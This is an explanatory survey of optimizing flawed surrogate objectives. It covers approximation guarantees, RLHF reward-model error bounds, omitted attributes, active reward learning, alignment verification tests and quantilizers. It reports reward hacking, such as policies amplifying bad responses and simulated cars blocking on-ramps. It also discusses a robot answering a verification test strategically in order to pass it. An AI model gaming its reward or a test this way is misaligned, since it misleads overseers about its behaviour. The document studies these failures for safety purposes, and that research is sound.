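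A set of 100,000 items picked without knowledge of H contains about 10,000 items from H and scores about 19,000. The surrogate returns the typical score for a set's size if that is within 5% of the set's true score, and returns the true score otherwise. For any particular set, the chance that the surrogate returns the true score is far less than one in a trillion. Even after millions of evaluations, an algorithm will almost certainly have no information about H, and its output will reach about 19% of the optimum. The surrogate satisfies the two-sided bound with a = 0.95 and b = 1.05, but there is no good α on the surrogate to carry over to the true objective.

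Horel and Singer's general results depend on the number of items n, the budget k and the curvature c. Curvature measures how much of an item's value the other items can make redundant. It is 0 if values simply add up, and 1 if some item can become worthless.

| Error ε | Result |
|---|---|
| at least n^(−1/2+β), for a fixed β between 0 and 1/2 | no algorithm with polynomially many evaluations can guarantee a constant ratio |
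| at least n^(−1/3+β) | the same, even if f is a coverage objective |
| δ/k | greedy guarantees at least 1 − 1/e − 16δ |
| any fixed ε below 1 | ranking items by individual score guarantees (1 − c) · ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))² |

In the first two cases, the ratio is at most 2/n^(β/2), which approaches zero as n grows. For greedy, the guarantee weakens as errors accumulate over many picks. With an error of 0.1%, the exact form of the bound guarantees 64% of the surrogate's optimum for 10 picks, 54% for 100 and 20% for 1,000.

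These constructions place the errors where they do the most harm. Horel and Singer note that when each set's error is an independent random factor, earlier work by Avinatan Hassidim and Singer achieves the best possible guarantees for many error distributions. An estimate based on random sampling may therefore be much safer than it looks in the table, but those guarantees don't apply to a learned model whose errors follow a pattern.

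### Learning an objective from past choices

With enough training examples, a learned surrogate is usually guaranteed to be accurate on most new sets drawn from the same distribution as the examples, but not on every set. Coverage objectives are easy to learn in this sense, because for any distribution and any fixed ε > 0, polynomially many examples are enough to predict nearly all scores to within a factor of 1 − ε.

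Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) prove in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* that sampled values of an objective aren't always enough to optimize it. Suppose a health service must choose k sites to open, and has records of which sites were open in past years and how many people they served. No algorithm that sees only polynomially many such records can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum, whatever distribution the records come from and however long the algorithm runs.

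In the construction, most of the n sites are "masking" sites, and the rest form groups of k. The sites in the one good group serve mostly different people, so opening all k serves many people. The sites in each bad group serve so many of the same people that opening all k serves few. But the first few sites opened in a group serve the same number of people whether the group is good or bad.

A record with a moderate number of open sites typically includes only a few from each group, so the number served doesn't depend on which group is good. A record with many open sites includes enough masking sites to serve everyone, so it doesn't show which group is good either. The service can't rely on masking sites alone, because k of them serve only a small share of the people. The records may reveal the groups, but they almost certainly contain no evidence about which one is good, so an algorithm can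 only guess.

The difficult part is finding coverage objectives that agree at first and then diverge. Balkanski and colleagues build them from the function p · (1 − (1 − 1/p)^y), the expected number of occupied boxes after y balls fall at random into p boxes. They combine versions of this function with different values of p, weighted so that the good and bad groups agree for small y.

Balkanski and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee more than 2^(−Ω(√log n)) of the optimum, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. This bound falls to zero as n grows, but more slowly than 1/n^δ for any δ > 0. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound as 2^(−Ω(√n)). That can't be right, because Balkanski and colleagues also describe an algorithm that achieves roughly n^(−1/4) for all monotone submodular objectives on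 a suitable distribution, which is more than 2^(−Ω(√n)) for large n.

The two-sided bound fails here because it holds for most sets drawn from the records' distribution but not for the sets the proof depends on. A whole good group rarely appears in the records, so the surrogate can assign it too low a value without measurably reducing its accuracy.

More informative records can solve the problem. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each record lists which people the open sites served. It also assumes that no record has more than k open sites, that every site appears reasonably often, and that sites are negatively correlated, so one site being open doesn't make others more likely to be open.

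1. For each site, find the people who appear in every record that includes that site. This list contains everyone the site serves, and perhaps others.
2. Run an α-approximation algorithm as if these lists were correct, and call the result T₂.
3. Return T₂ with probability 1/2. Otherwise, return T₁, the set of sites in the first record.

In the four-site example, suppose site A was open in only two records. In one, A and B together served all twelve people, and in the other, A and C together served persons 1–10. The algorithm would count persons 1–10 as served by A, although A serves only 1–6. A third record, in which A and D together served persons 1–6 and 11, would correct this error.

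Each site's list includes everyone the site serves, so T₂ appears to serve at least α · OPT people. Some of these people may be listed by mistake, but anyone wrongly on a site's list must have been served by other sites in every record that includes that site. Negative correlation implies that those other sites are open at least as often across all records as in the ones that include the site. Almost every record therefore serves this person, and with high probability the first one does. So T₁ and T₂ together serve everyone T₂ appears to serve, and choosing between them at random achieves at least α/2 of the optimum on average.

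If step 2 uses the greedy algorithm, the guarantee is about 32%. With unlimited computing time it is 50%, the best possible under these conditions. Chen and colleagues prove that dropping any one of the three conditions makes a constant ratio impossible for some distributions.

Qian and colleagues prove that, for greedy selection, local search and gradient descent in certain settings, it is enough for a surrogate to be accurate on the solutions that the optimizer examines during its search. Greedy examines at most nk sets, a tiny share of the possible ones. But its path depends on the surrogate, so someone collecting data has to predict the path first. Qian and colleagues construct plausible search paths from existing data and train a model on them. Their method had the best average rank among 25 methods on a standard set of design tasks, although the theorems don't guarantee that the constructed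 paths are the right ones.

### Rewards learned from data

Rewards usually have no natural zero, so differences between them are more meaningful than ratios. If a surrogate differs from the true objective by at most ε on every choice, a choice within δ of the surrogate's maximum is within δ + 2ε of the true maximum, because the surrogate may overestimate that choice by up to ε and underestimate the best one by up to ε. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a version of this for agents that act over time, showing that if two reward functions are close everywhere, every policy has a similar expected return under both.

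A measure of how close two reward functions are has to account for their scale. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023) that multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number gives two functions that are almost equal but rank all policies in opposite orders. Their distance measures first remove differences in scale and other differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. The resulting number gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, where regret is the true reward lost by optimizing the wrong reward function.

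Developers who train a reward model usually measure its average error on a sample of responses instead. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how misleading this can be. Suppose a language model gives a bad response once in a thousand times. Both the true and learned rewards are 0 for good responses, but for bad ones the true reward is −1 and the learned reward is +1. The mean squared error is only 0.004, because bad responses are rare.

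If training maximizes the learned reward with the KL penalty discussed earlier, weighted by β, the best policy multiplies the odds of a bad response by e^(1/β). The model gives bad responses about 0.3% of the time with β = 1 and 96% of the time with β = 0.1, even though the learned reward and its measured error are the same in both cases.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a general bound. Let h be the true reward, r the learned one, and π_h and π_r the policies that maximize the penalized objective for each. If J is the penalized objective with the true reward, then

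J(π_h) − J(π_r) ≤ (C/2β) · Var(h − r).

The variance of the error is taken over a distribution ρ of responses, such as the one that supplied the labels. C is the largest factor by which any response is more likely under a best policy than under ρ, counting the best policies for r, for h and for every weighted average of the two. The theorem assumes that the number of possible responses is finite, that ρ includes every response the original model can give, and that training finds the exact best policy. In the example with β = 0.1, C is about 960 and the bound is 19, while the actual loss is 1.6. The bound is loose, but the large C reflects the cause of the loss, which is that the trained policy gives some responses hundreds of times more often than the data did.

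*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) has a similar bound, which multiplies the reward model's training error by a coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from the training data. Both papers use low average error where the transfer result assumes accuracy on every choice. Low error on the training distribution therefore guarantees low regret only if the trained policy stays close to the training data.

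One remedy is Dandapanthula and colleagues' envelope sampling, which has people label more of the responses that the policy might give often after training on some reward close to the current one. Suppose there are 1,000 different bad responses, β is 0.1, and each label corrects the reward only for the labeled response. Even with 1.8 million labels on the original model's responses, there would be at least a 95% chance that the trained policy gives bad responses more than 20% of the time. With envelope sampling, about 20,000 labels would correct the reward for all the bad responses with 95% probability. The difference should be smaller when a reward model generalizes from one response to similar ones. The method reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, but its theory assumes that the true reward is near the current surrogate, which one usually can't check.

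Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation between the two rewards under a base policy, such as typical human driving. If the correlation is ρ, the gain in true reward over the base policy is at least

(1/ρ) · (gain in surrogate reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)),

with each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. Here χ² measures how much more often the new policy reaches some situations and actions than the base policy does. The theorem requires that it never reach any that the base policy never reaches. With a correlation of 0.8 and a surrogate gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.19 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. This supports limiting how far optimization moves a policy.

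Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on surrogates in five environments. Every surrogate correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing it without restriction lowered the true reward. The table gives medians over five runs.

| Task | Flaw in the surrogate | True reward, base policy | True reward after training on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | rewards average speed, not short commutes | −2,280 | −57,380 |
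| Pandemic response | omits political costs | −12.3 | −29.6 |
| Insulin dosing | puts the cost of insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot training | uses a smaller, less robust reward model | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | also rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.9 | 2.4 |

In the traffic simulation, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved faster, which raised average speed, while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely block on-ramps, so the correlation measured on their behavior did not reflect this failure.

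People's judgments can also mislead a reward model systematically. Someone may value a situation for what it leads to, and a reward model may learn to treat it as valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which even slight confusion of this kind causes severe misalignment once a policy optimizes the learned reward.

### Objectives that leave something out

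A surrogate may also entirely omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which a person wants more of, and a resource limit that forces trade-offs between them. A robot receives an objective that depends on only some of the attributes. If its optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

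Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The surrogate includes only revenue and quality. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the others at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system raises revenue and quality equally, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes are 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and quality are both 7.1 and the other two are 0.

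If no attribute can be negative, the final state still has 71% of the maximum utility. The transfer proof shows that any state maximizing the surrogate must have at least half of the maximum, because the surrogate never exceeds the true total and equals half of it at the best state. A system can meet this guarantee and still eliminate diversity and well-being, leaving people worse off than before.

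If omitted attributes can fall far below zero, there may be no guarantee. Suppose utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each attribute matters more the scarcer it is, and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 0. The best state is x = y = 0, with a utility of −2. A robot that maximizes x alone pushes y to its minimum. Utility is then about −148 if the minimum is −5, and about −22,000 if it is −10. No positive constants a and b can relate the two objectives, because as the minimum is lowered, the surrogate keeps rising while the true utility falls without bound.

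Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when this happens for every surrogate that omits an attribute. For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any u, every optimization method that keeps improving the surrogate towards its maximum eventually drives utility below u if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it a robot can maximize some incomplete surrogate while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

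The problem disappears if the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, since every gain in a suitable surrogate is then a gain in utility. This is hard to do for attributes nobody has listed. A person can also update the surrogate as the world changes, choosing the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, the person should choose revenue and quality until all four attributes reach 5, then stop the system.

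Utility is then sure to rise between updates if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough. Combining the two remedies, with a new pair of attributes to trade off at each update, leads to the best possible state if utility is concave and the resource limit is convex. This also requires that the person can recognize which attributes matter most at each step and that the robot doesn't interfere with the updates.

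## How have submodular surrogates behaved in reward learning?

People can often convey what they value to a robot more easily by comparing two behaviors than by writing down a reward function. In active reward learning, a robot shows a person a few behaviors, asks which is best, and uses the answer to choose its next question. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so the robot usually picks one question at a time, using a surrogate objective to score the candidates.

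In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed a surrogate called volume removal, with a guarantee based on submodularity. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues showed that a question can get the highest possible score on this surrogate even when the robot learns nothing from the answer.

### Volume removal

The reward for a behavior is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. The robot knows the features but not the person's weights, ω, so it starts with a probability distribution over them. It also needs a model of how people answer, P(q | ω), which gives the probability that a person with weights ω picks option q. In the usual model, people pick better options more often but sometimes make mistakes.

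After an answer q, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each ω by P(q | ω) and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Volume removal measures how much probability the multiplication takes away before the rescaling. If p(q) is the average of P(q | ω) over the robot's current beliefs, answer q removes 1 − p(q). The robot expects this answer with probability p(q), so the expected volume removed is

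Σ p(q) · (1 − p(q)) = 1 − Σ p(q)².

This makes sense if people never make mistakes. Each answer then rules out some weights, and the best question rules out half of them whichever way the person answers.

Volume removal also has diminishing returns, because a question can remove only the volume that earlier answers have left. The greedy proof therefore extends to questions chosen in light of earlier answers. Choosing the highest-scoring question each time removes, in expectation, at least 1 − 1/e of the volume that the best strategy would remove with the same number of questions.

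### Choosing between identical options

The proof that a useless question can get the top score is short.

1. The probabilities p(q) of the K options sum to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when each is 1/K. No question can score above 1 − 1/K.
2. If all K options are the same behavior, the model gives each a probability of 1/K, whatever the person's weights.
3. The question therefore scores exactly 1 − 1/K, the maximum. But the answer multiplies the probability of every ω by the same number, and rescaling restores the robot's original beliefs.

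The paper's proof averages the squared probabilities instead of squaring the averages, so it would give a perfectly informative question a score of 0. The theorem still holds for the formula above, which matches the one the robot uses to compute scores.

The table compares four questions with two options each. The last column is the expected information about ω, in bits.

| Question | Volume removed | Information |
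|---|---|---|
| The options are identical | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half of the possible weights favor the first option 75% of the time, the other half 25% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 60% of the possible weights always lead to the first option, 40% to the second | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Half always lead to the first option, half to the second | 0.50 | 1 |

Volume removal gives the first and last questions the same score and the third a lower one. A better optimizer wouldn't help. Ten questions that each offer two identical options remove 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or 99.9%, of the volume, the most that any ten two-option questions can remove. The robot achieves an approximation ratio of 1 but learns nothing. The transfer bound doesn't apply because each of these questions provides 0 bits of information, and no multiple of 0 is as large as the surrogate's score of 1/2.

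### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed scoring questions by the information itself. For a question with answer q, this is

H(q) − E[H(q | ω)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights. Identical options score 1 − 1 = 0, while the perfectly informative question scores 1 − 0 = 1. The measure also favors questions that are easy to answer. A household robot that used volume removal might ask whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, which splits the possible speeds evenly but leaves most people guessing.

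The 2019 paper claimed that greedy selection also has a submodular guarantee for information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) corrected this, because the guarantee fails when later questions can depend on earlier answers. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that someone wants a cautious car. People who want a cautious car always prefer the first of two ways of overtaking, while people who want a fast one are equally likely to prefer either. At the start, a question about overtaking is worth about 0.05 bits. After an answer reveals that the person wants a fast car, the same question is worth 1 bit, so its value has grown instead of shrinking.

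In both papers, the robot stops asking when no question is worth its cost. The same example shows that this rule can make it stop too early. Suppose the only two questions are about speed and overtaking, and each costs 0.085 bits. Asking about speed yields 0.081 bits, so the robot stops. But asking about speed, and then about overtaking only if the person wants a fast car, yields 0.091 bits and costs 0.086 on average. The proof of the rule doesn't cover this plan because it treats later questions as fixed in advance.

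The 2020 paper also points out that the older guarantee, though valid, implies little about learning because it concerns volume before rescaling. A robot could therefore optimize either a surrogate with a guarantee or the quantity it needed, which had none.

### Why the flawed surrogate had worked

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated environments, including a driving task and a robot that tosses objects into baskets. They simulated 100 people with random reward weights and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. Learning was faster with information gain in all four environments, and the simulated people made fewer mistakes, especially on early questions. Allowing an "about equal" answer improved volume removal considerably, because identical options no longer got the top score, but information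 gain still performed better.

Experiments with people had the same result. Fifteen participants answered questions in the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve did so with a physical robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings, and in both simulations volume removal produced significantly more pairs that they couldn't tell apart. They also preferred the behavior the robot learned from information gain.

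Volume removal had nevertheless been a leading method, and it did help robots learn. In one study in the 2020 paper, 15 people each trained a robot arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 volume-removal questions. They preferred the robot trained with questions.

Bıyık and colleagues attribute this success to the difficulty of optimizing the surrogate. Its score has many local maxima, many of which happened to be informative questions, and the search usually stopped at one of them before finding identical options. A search that always found the global maximum could have made the robot useless. This explanation does not depend on the submodular guarantee.

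This episode is over. Bıyık's 2022 thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, chooses comparisons by how much information they are expected to provide. Developers of language models commonly ask people to compare a model's responses to the same prompt. Envelope sampling, which Dandapanthula and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses another criterion, which is whether the trained model might often give a response. A comparison can be very informative about the reward function and still be a poor use of a label if it concerns responses the trained model will never give.

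### Teaching every constraint

Approximation does less harm when an algorithm must meet every requirement and can fall short only on cost. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a teacher who knows the reward function and wants to convey it with as few demonstrations as possible. If the teacher takes action a in some state instead of b, the learner can infer that

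ω · (μ_a − μ_b) ≥ 0,

where μ_a lists the total of each feature that the teacher expects after taking a and acting optimally from then on. Future features count for less. The full set of these inequalities describes every reward function for which the teacher's policy is optimal.

Each demonstration reveals some of the inequalities, so teaching all of them is a set cover problem. Brown and Niekum's algorithm removes redundant inequalities, then repeatedly adds the demonstration that reveals the most new ones until none are missing. Suppose there are six inequalities. Demonstration P reveals 1–3, Q reveals 4–6, and R reveals 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy algorithm picks R first and then needs both P and Q, which would have been enough on their own. The learner sees one unnecessary demonstration but ends up with the same six inequalities.

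Brown and Niekum give their algorithm a ratio of 1 − 1/e, but that guarantee applies to how many inequalities a fixed number of demonstrations can reveal. The number of demonstrations needed to reveal them all has only the weaker logarithmic guarantee for set cover. With 20 inequalities, the greedy algorithm may need up to 3.6 times the minimum number of demonstrations.

An older method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes instead chose demonstrations to shrink the volume of weights that remained possible. It estimated that volume from random samples. The table gives averages over 20 random grid worlds with eight features, and includes the older method's results with the fewest and the most samples.

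| Method | Demonstrated actions | Wrong actions by the learner | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31% | 568 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 19% | 10,291 |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 |

Volume was again a poor surrogate. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the learner gets two opposite inequalities, which together form an equation. The set of weights that satisfy it has zero volume, so the older method stops, even though those weights may represent many very different reward functions.

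### Testing whether a robot is aligned

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses similar inequalities to design a "driver's test" for robots. A robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal for its own reward function is also optimal for the person's. For each pair of an optimal and a suboptimal action, the robot's weights must satisfy the inequality with > in place of ≥. With ≥, a robot whose reward is always zero would pass, although it has no reason to prefer any action to another.

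In one example, a robot on an island gets 50 points for reaching its goal, and loses 1 point for each step on land and 50 for each step in water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot. The first checks that it would rather go to the goal than keep walking, and the second checks that it would rather walk on land than enter the water. A test that covered only half of the constraints might leave out the second question, so a robot that liked water could pass.

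If a tester uses greedy set cover to choose questions and continues until they cover every constraint, the test may be longer than necessary, but passing it proves as much as passing the shortest test. This conclusion requires several assumptions:

- the robot acts optimally for some reward function, which is a weighted sum of features that it shares with the tester;
- the tester's own reward function is correct;
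- the robot's answers reflect the reward function it acts on.

The last assumption matters most if a robot might have a reason to pass the test. Failing the test also proves less than passing it. If the person considers two actions equally good and the robot assigns a much lower value to one, the robot can fail even though it always chooses the other.

The questions must also reveal the robot's rewards or its preferences between trajectories. If a tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that is indifferent between a good action and a bad one may name the good one when asked and take the bad one later. Of the three such tests that Brown and colleagues tried, the one based on the set-cover teaching algorithm was the most accurate, but it can still pass misaligned robots. Those errors come from the type of question, so finding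 a smaller cover wouldn't fix them.

When the person can't write down a reward function, the test has to rely on their answers to earlier comparisons. In a driving simulation with synthetic answers, one test needed only six of its original 100 comparisons to reach perfect accuracy. A pilot study with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy. These tests also allow the robot to lose up to ε in value.

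### Asking permission for side effects

A robot can also ask about possible side effects before it acts. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that has no policy whose side effects are all known to be acceptable. In their poster, they describe the aim as minimizing the expected number of questions before the robot either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

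For example, suppose a robot has two ways to fetch a box. Both require opening a door, and one also requires moving a vase, while the other requires crossing a carpet. If the owner would forbid all three, asking about the door first rules out both routes with one question, while asking about the vase and then the carpet takes two. If the owner would allow the door and the vase, the robot needs to ask about both before it can use the first route. Asking in a bad order wastes the owner's time, but it doesn't lead the robot to do anything without permission.

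Zhang and colleagues show that their objectives are adaptive submodular, the same property that supports volume removal's guarantee. In their experiments, the algorithm asked nearly as few questions as possible and took much less computation than finding the optimal questions. A poor approximation makes the robot ask more questions, because it doesn't stop until it has an answer. The robot's safety depends instead on a complete list of possible side effects, an accurate model of which policies cause them, and correct answers from the owner.

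*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, an earlier paper by the same authors, also holds that a trustworthy agent should change only what the user has explicitly permitted. Its method chooses questions to minimize the agent's worst-case regret. Less useful questions could leave the agent with a slower route, but it would still have permission for everything it did.

### Reinforcement learning with diminishing rewards

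A submodular function can also be the reward itself. Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards for each state an agent visits, so the agent can do well by returning repeatedly to the best place. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the reward over the whole set of visited states. A drone surveying gorilla nests, for example, earns no extra reward for flying over the same nests twice.

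The SubPO algorithm adjusts a policy to favor actions that lead to large marginal gains. In simulations, a drone trained with additive rewards got stuck over an area with many nests, while one trained with SubPO covered more ground. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stand still with additive rewards and to explore with submodular ones.

The greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee doesn't extend to this setting in general. A drone can only visit places along a connected path, so an early move may put the best areas out of reach. Prajapat and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum, even when the outcome of every action is certain. The proof assumes that NP-hard problems have no randomized algorithms with running times around n^(polylog n), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

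Submodular rewards allow constant-factor guarantees in two special cases. If every state has its own action that takes the agent there from anywhere, apart from random misses, a suitable algorithm guarantees 1 − 1/e of the optimal value. In general environments, SubPO guarantees 1 − c of the optimal value, where the curvature c is the largest share of a state's value that other visits can make redundant. With c = 0.2, this is 80%. But in the nest survey, a second visit to the same place is worth nothing, so c = 1 and the guarantee is zero. The good results on such coverage tasks therefore come without a constant-factor guarantee.

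In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) get a constant-factor guarantee by applying diminishing returns across agents instead of over time. At each step, a team of drones earns a reward for the distinct objects it can see, and its total reward is the sum over all steps. A drone can therefore earn the same reward again by staying where it is, which avoids the difficulty in Prajapat and colleagues' hardness result.

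The algorithm trains the drones one after another, rewarding each for what it adds to the earlier ones. With K drones, H steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, the expected total is, with high probability, at least

½ · (best expected total) − εKH,

where ε is the sampling error. Five drones over 20 steps with ε = 0.01 lose at most one point to sampling, out of a possible 20. The factor of 1/2 comes from imagining an optimal team that joins the trained one. By submodularity, each newcomer adds no more than the trained drone in the same position did, so the optimal team's total is at most twice the trained team's.

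The result requires that the drones move independently, without blocking or colliding with each other. If the team must also learn how its actions affect its movements, a second algorithm's average reward approaches at least half of the optimum over many episodes. When each agent picks one action per round, *Effective Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Online Coordination Beyond Submodular Objectives* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a better ratio of 1 − c/e, which is never below 63%.

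These guarantees cover expected total reward. Suppose the first of two drones can watch either objects 1 and 2 or objects 3 and 4, while the second can watch only objects 1 and 2. Both choices earn the first drone the same reward during training. If it chooses objects 1 and 2, the second drone adds nothing, and the team gets half of the best possible reward and leaves objects 3 and 4 unwatched.

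## Is an agent safer if it optimizes only approximately?

Robots that used volume removal learned what people wanted only because their search usually stopped before reaching the maximum of the surrogate objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, utility rises at first as the system increases its surrogate, then falls. Both cases suggest that an agent with a flawed surrogate does less damage if it optimizes that surrogate less strongly.

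A constant-factor guarantee does little to make an agent safer, though it is reasonable to hope that optimizing only approximately would help. In the recommendation example, utility peaks when the surrogate is at 71% of its maximum. A guarantee of at least 63% allows the system to stop there, but it also allows the system to continue until the surrogate reaches its maximum, where utility is lower.

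### Low guarantees, low scores and limits on selection

Suppose a planner chooses one of 1,000 plans for a day's deliveries, and its surrogate objective is the number of parcels delivered. One plan delivers 100 parcels because the drivers speed past a school. Another 99 plans deliver 90 parcels each and harm nobody. The other 900 deliver 50 each, and one of them blocks a hospital entrance. A human dispatcher working without the planner is equally likely to pick any of the 1,000 plans.

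| How the company chooses a plan | Average parcels delivered | Chance of a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher picks | 54 | 0.2% |
| The planner maximizes parcels | 100 | 100% |
| The planner has a 63% guarantee | 90 to 100 | anything from 0% to 100% |
| The planner always blocks the hospital | 50 | 100% |
| The planner picks at random from the best 100 plans | 90 | 1% |

The 63% guarantee rules out the 900 slow plans but still permits the speeding plan, because that plan is the exact maximum and so satisfies every approximation guarantee. Lowering the guarantee to 50% keeps all the plans already permitted and adds more, including the one that blocks the hospital.

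A low actual score doesn't make an agent safer. The planner that blocks the hospital delivers half as many parcels as it could, but the surrogate doesn't include the harm, and delivering fewer parcels doesn't reduce it. Satisficers, which accept any option above some threshold, have the same problem unless something else determines which acceptable option they take. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions the common objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because that is a very effective way to reach the threshold.

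The planner in the last row is much safer than the maximizer and delivers almost as many parcels. It is safer because the limit on how it selects a plan keeps it from concentrating on the speeding plan, however high that plan's surrogate score is.

### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor called this kind of agent a quantilizer. It needs a base distribution D of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a human might take. It ranks these actions by the surrogate and draws one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by their probabilities under D. The planner in the table has q = 0.1.

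Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that action a causes, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The proof that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's has two steps.

1. The top fraction has total probability q under D. The quantilizer divides those probabilities by q so that they sum to 1, and gives every other action a probability of 0. If the cutoff falls within an action's share, the quantilizer keeps only part of that share. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
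2. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions. The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side is the base's expected harm divided by q.

If the dispatcher's choices cause an average of €20 of damage a day, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes an average of at most €200 a day. With q = 0.01, the limit is €2,000. The proof doesn't use the surrogate, so the bound holds however wrong the surrogate is, and nobody has to write down c.

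No rule with the same protection scores higher than a quantilizer. If a rule took some action more than 1/q times as often as the base does, a harm caused only by that action would break the bound. So every rule with this protection must keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q. A quantilizer scores highest within those caps because it fills them from the top of the ranking.

A quantilizer has no constant-factor guarantee. If a bug made the surrogate score the speeding plan at a million parcels, the planner would still choose that plan only 1% of the time, so the planner's average score would be about 1% of the maximum. The cap on that probability is what protects the school, and the low ratio is a side effect of the cap.

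The bound weakens as q shrinks. If the dispatcher causes an accident once in a million days, the bound limits the agent to causing it at most once in 100,000 days when q = 0.1, but allows it every day when q is one in a million. Someone who wants results far beyond what the base normally achieves needs a small q, for which the bound gives little protection.

The bound also weakens when an agent quantilizes repeatedly. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps in a row, each with a 1% chance under the base distribution, so that the base distribution leads to disaster once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 could take each step 10% of the time and cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts. If the agent instead quantilizes over whole three-step plans, it causes the disaster at most once in 100,000 attempts. MIRI also lists repeated games among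 the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly. A quantilizer does, however, avoid the satisficer's problem of building a maximizer, provided that the base distribution rarely does so.

### When the surrogate also leaves out benefits

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a lower bound on a quantilizer's score on the true objective. If the surrogate never underestimates an action, and overestimates by at most k on average under the base distribution, then the quantilizer's expected true score is at least its expected surrogate score minus k/q. Suppose each harmful delivery plan is as bad as losing 1,000 parcels. The surrogate then overestimates the dispatcher's plans by 2 on average, so the bound guarantees the quantilizer a true score of about 70. It actually achieves 80, while the dispatcher achieves 52 and the maximizer −900.

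Carey's post *When to use quantilization* explains intuitively why k might be small. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't forget the ones they often cause themselves.

The guarantee disappears if the surrogate can also omit large benefits. Suppose half of a dispatcher's plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden harm of 100. The omissions average zero, but a quantilizer whose surrogate ranks the harmful half higher will pick only from that half. Carey proves that if omissions can be arbitrarily good or bad, imitating the base exactly is the only strategy with any guarantee. If the omitted harms have a limit and the omitted benefits don't, either imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee, and anything in between is worse.

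Carey also tested quantilizers trained on human play in three simulated tasks. In one, the surrogate rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize it leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on the true objective in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory provided a guarantee only in pinball, so these results are stronger evidence about the maximizers' failures than about the theorem.

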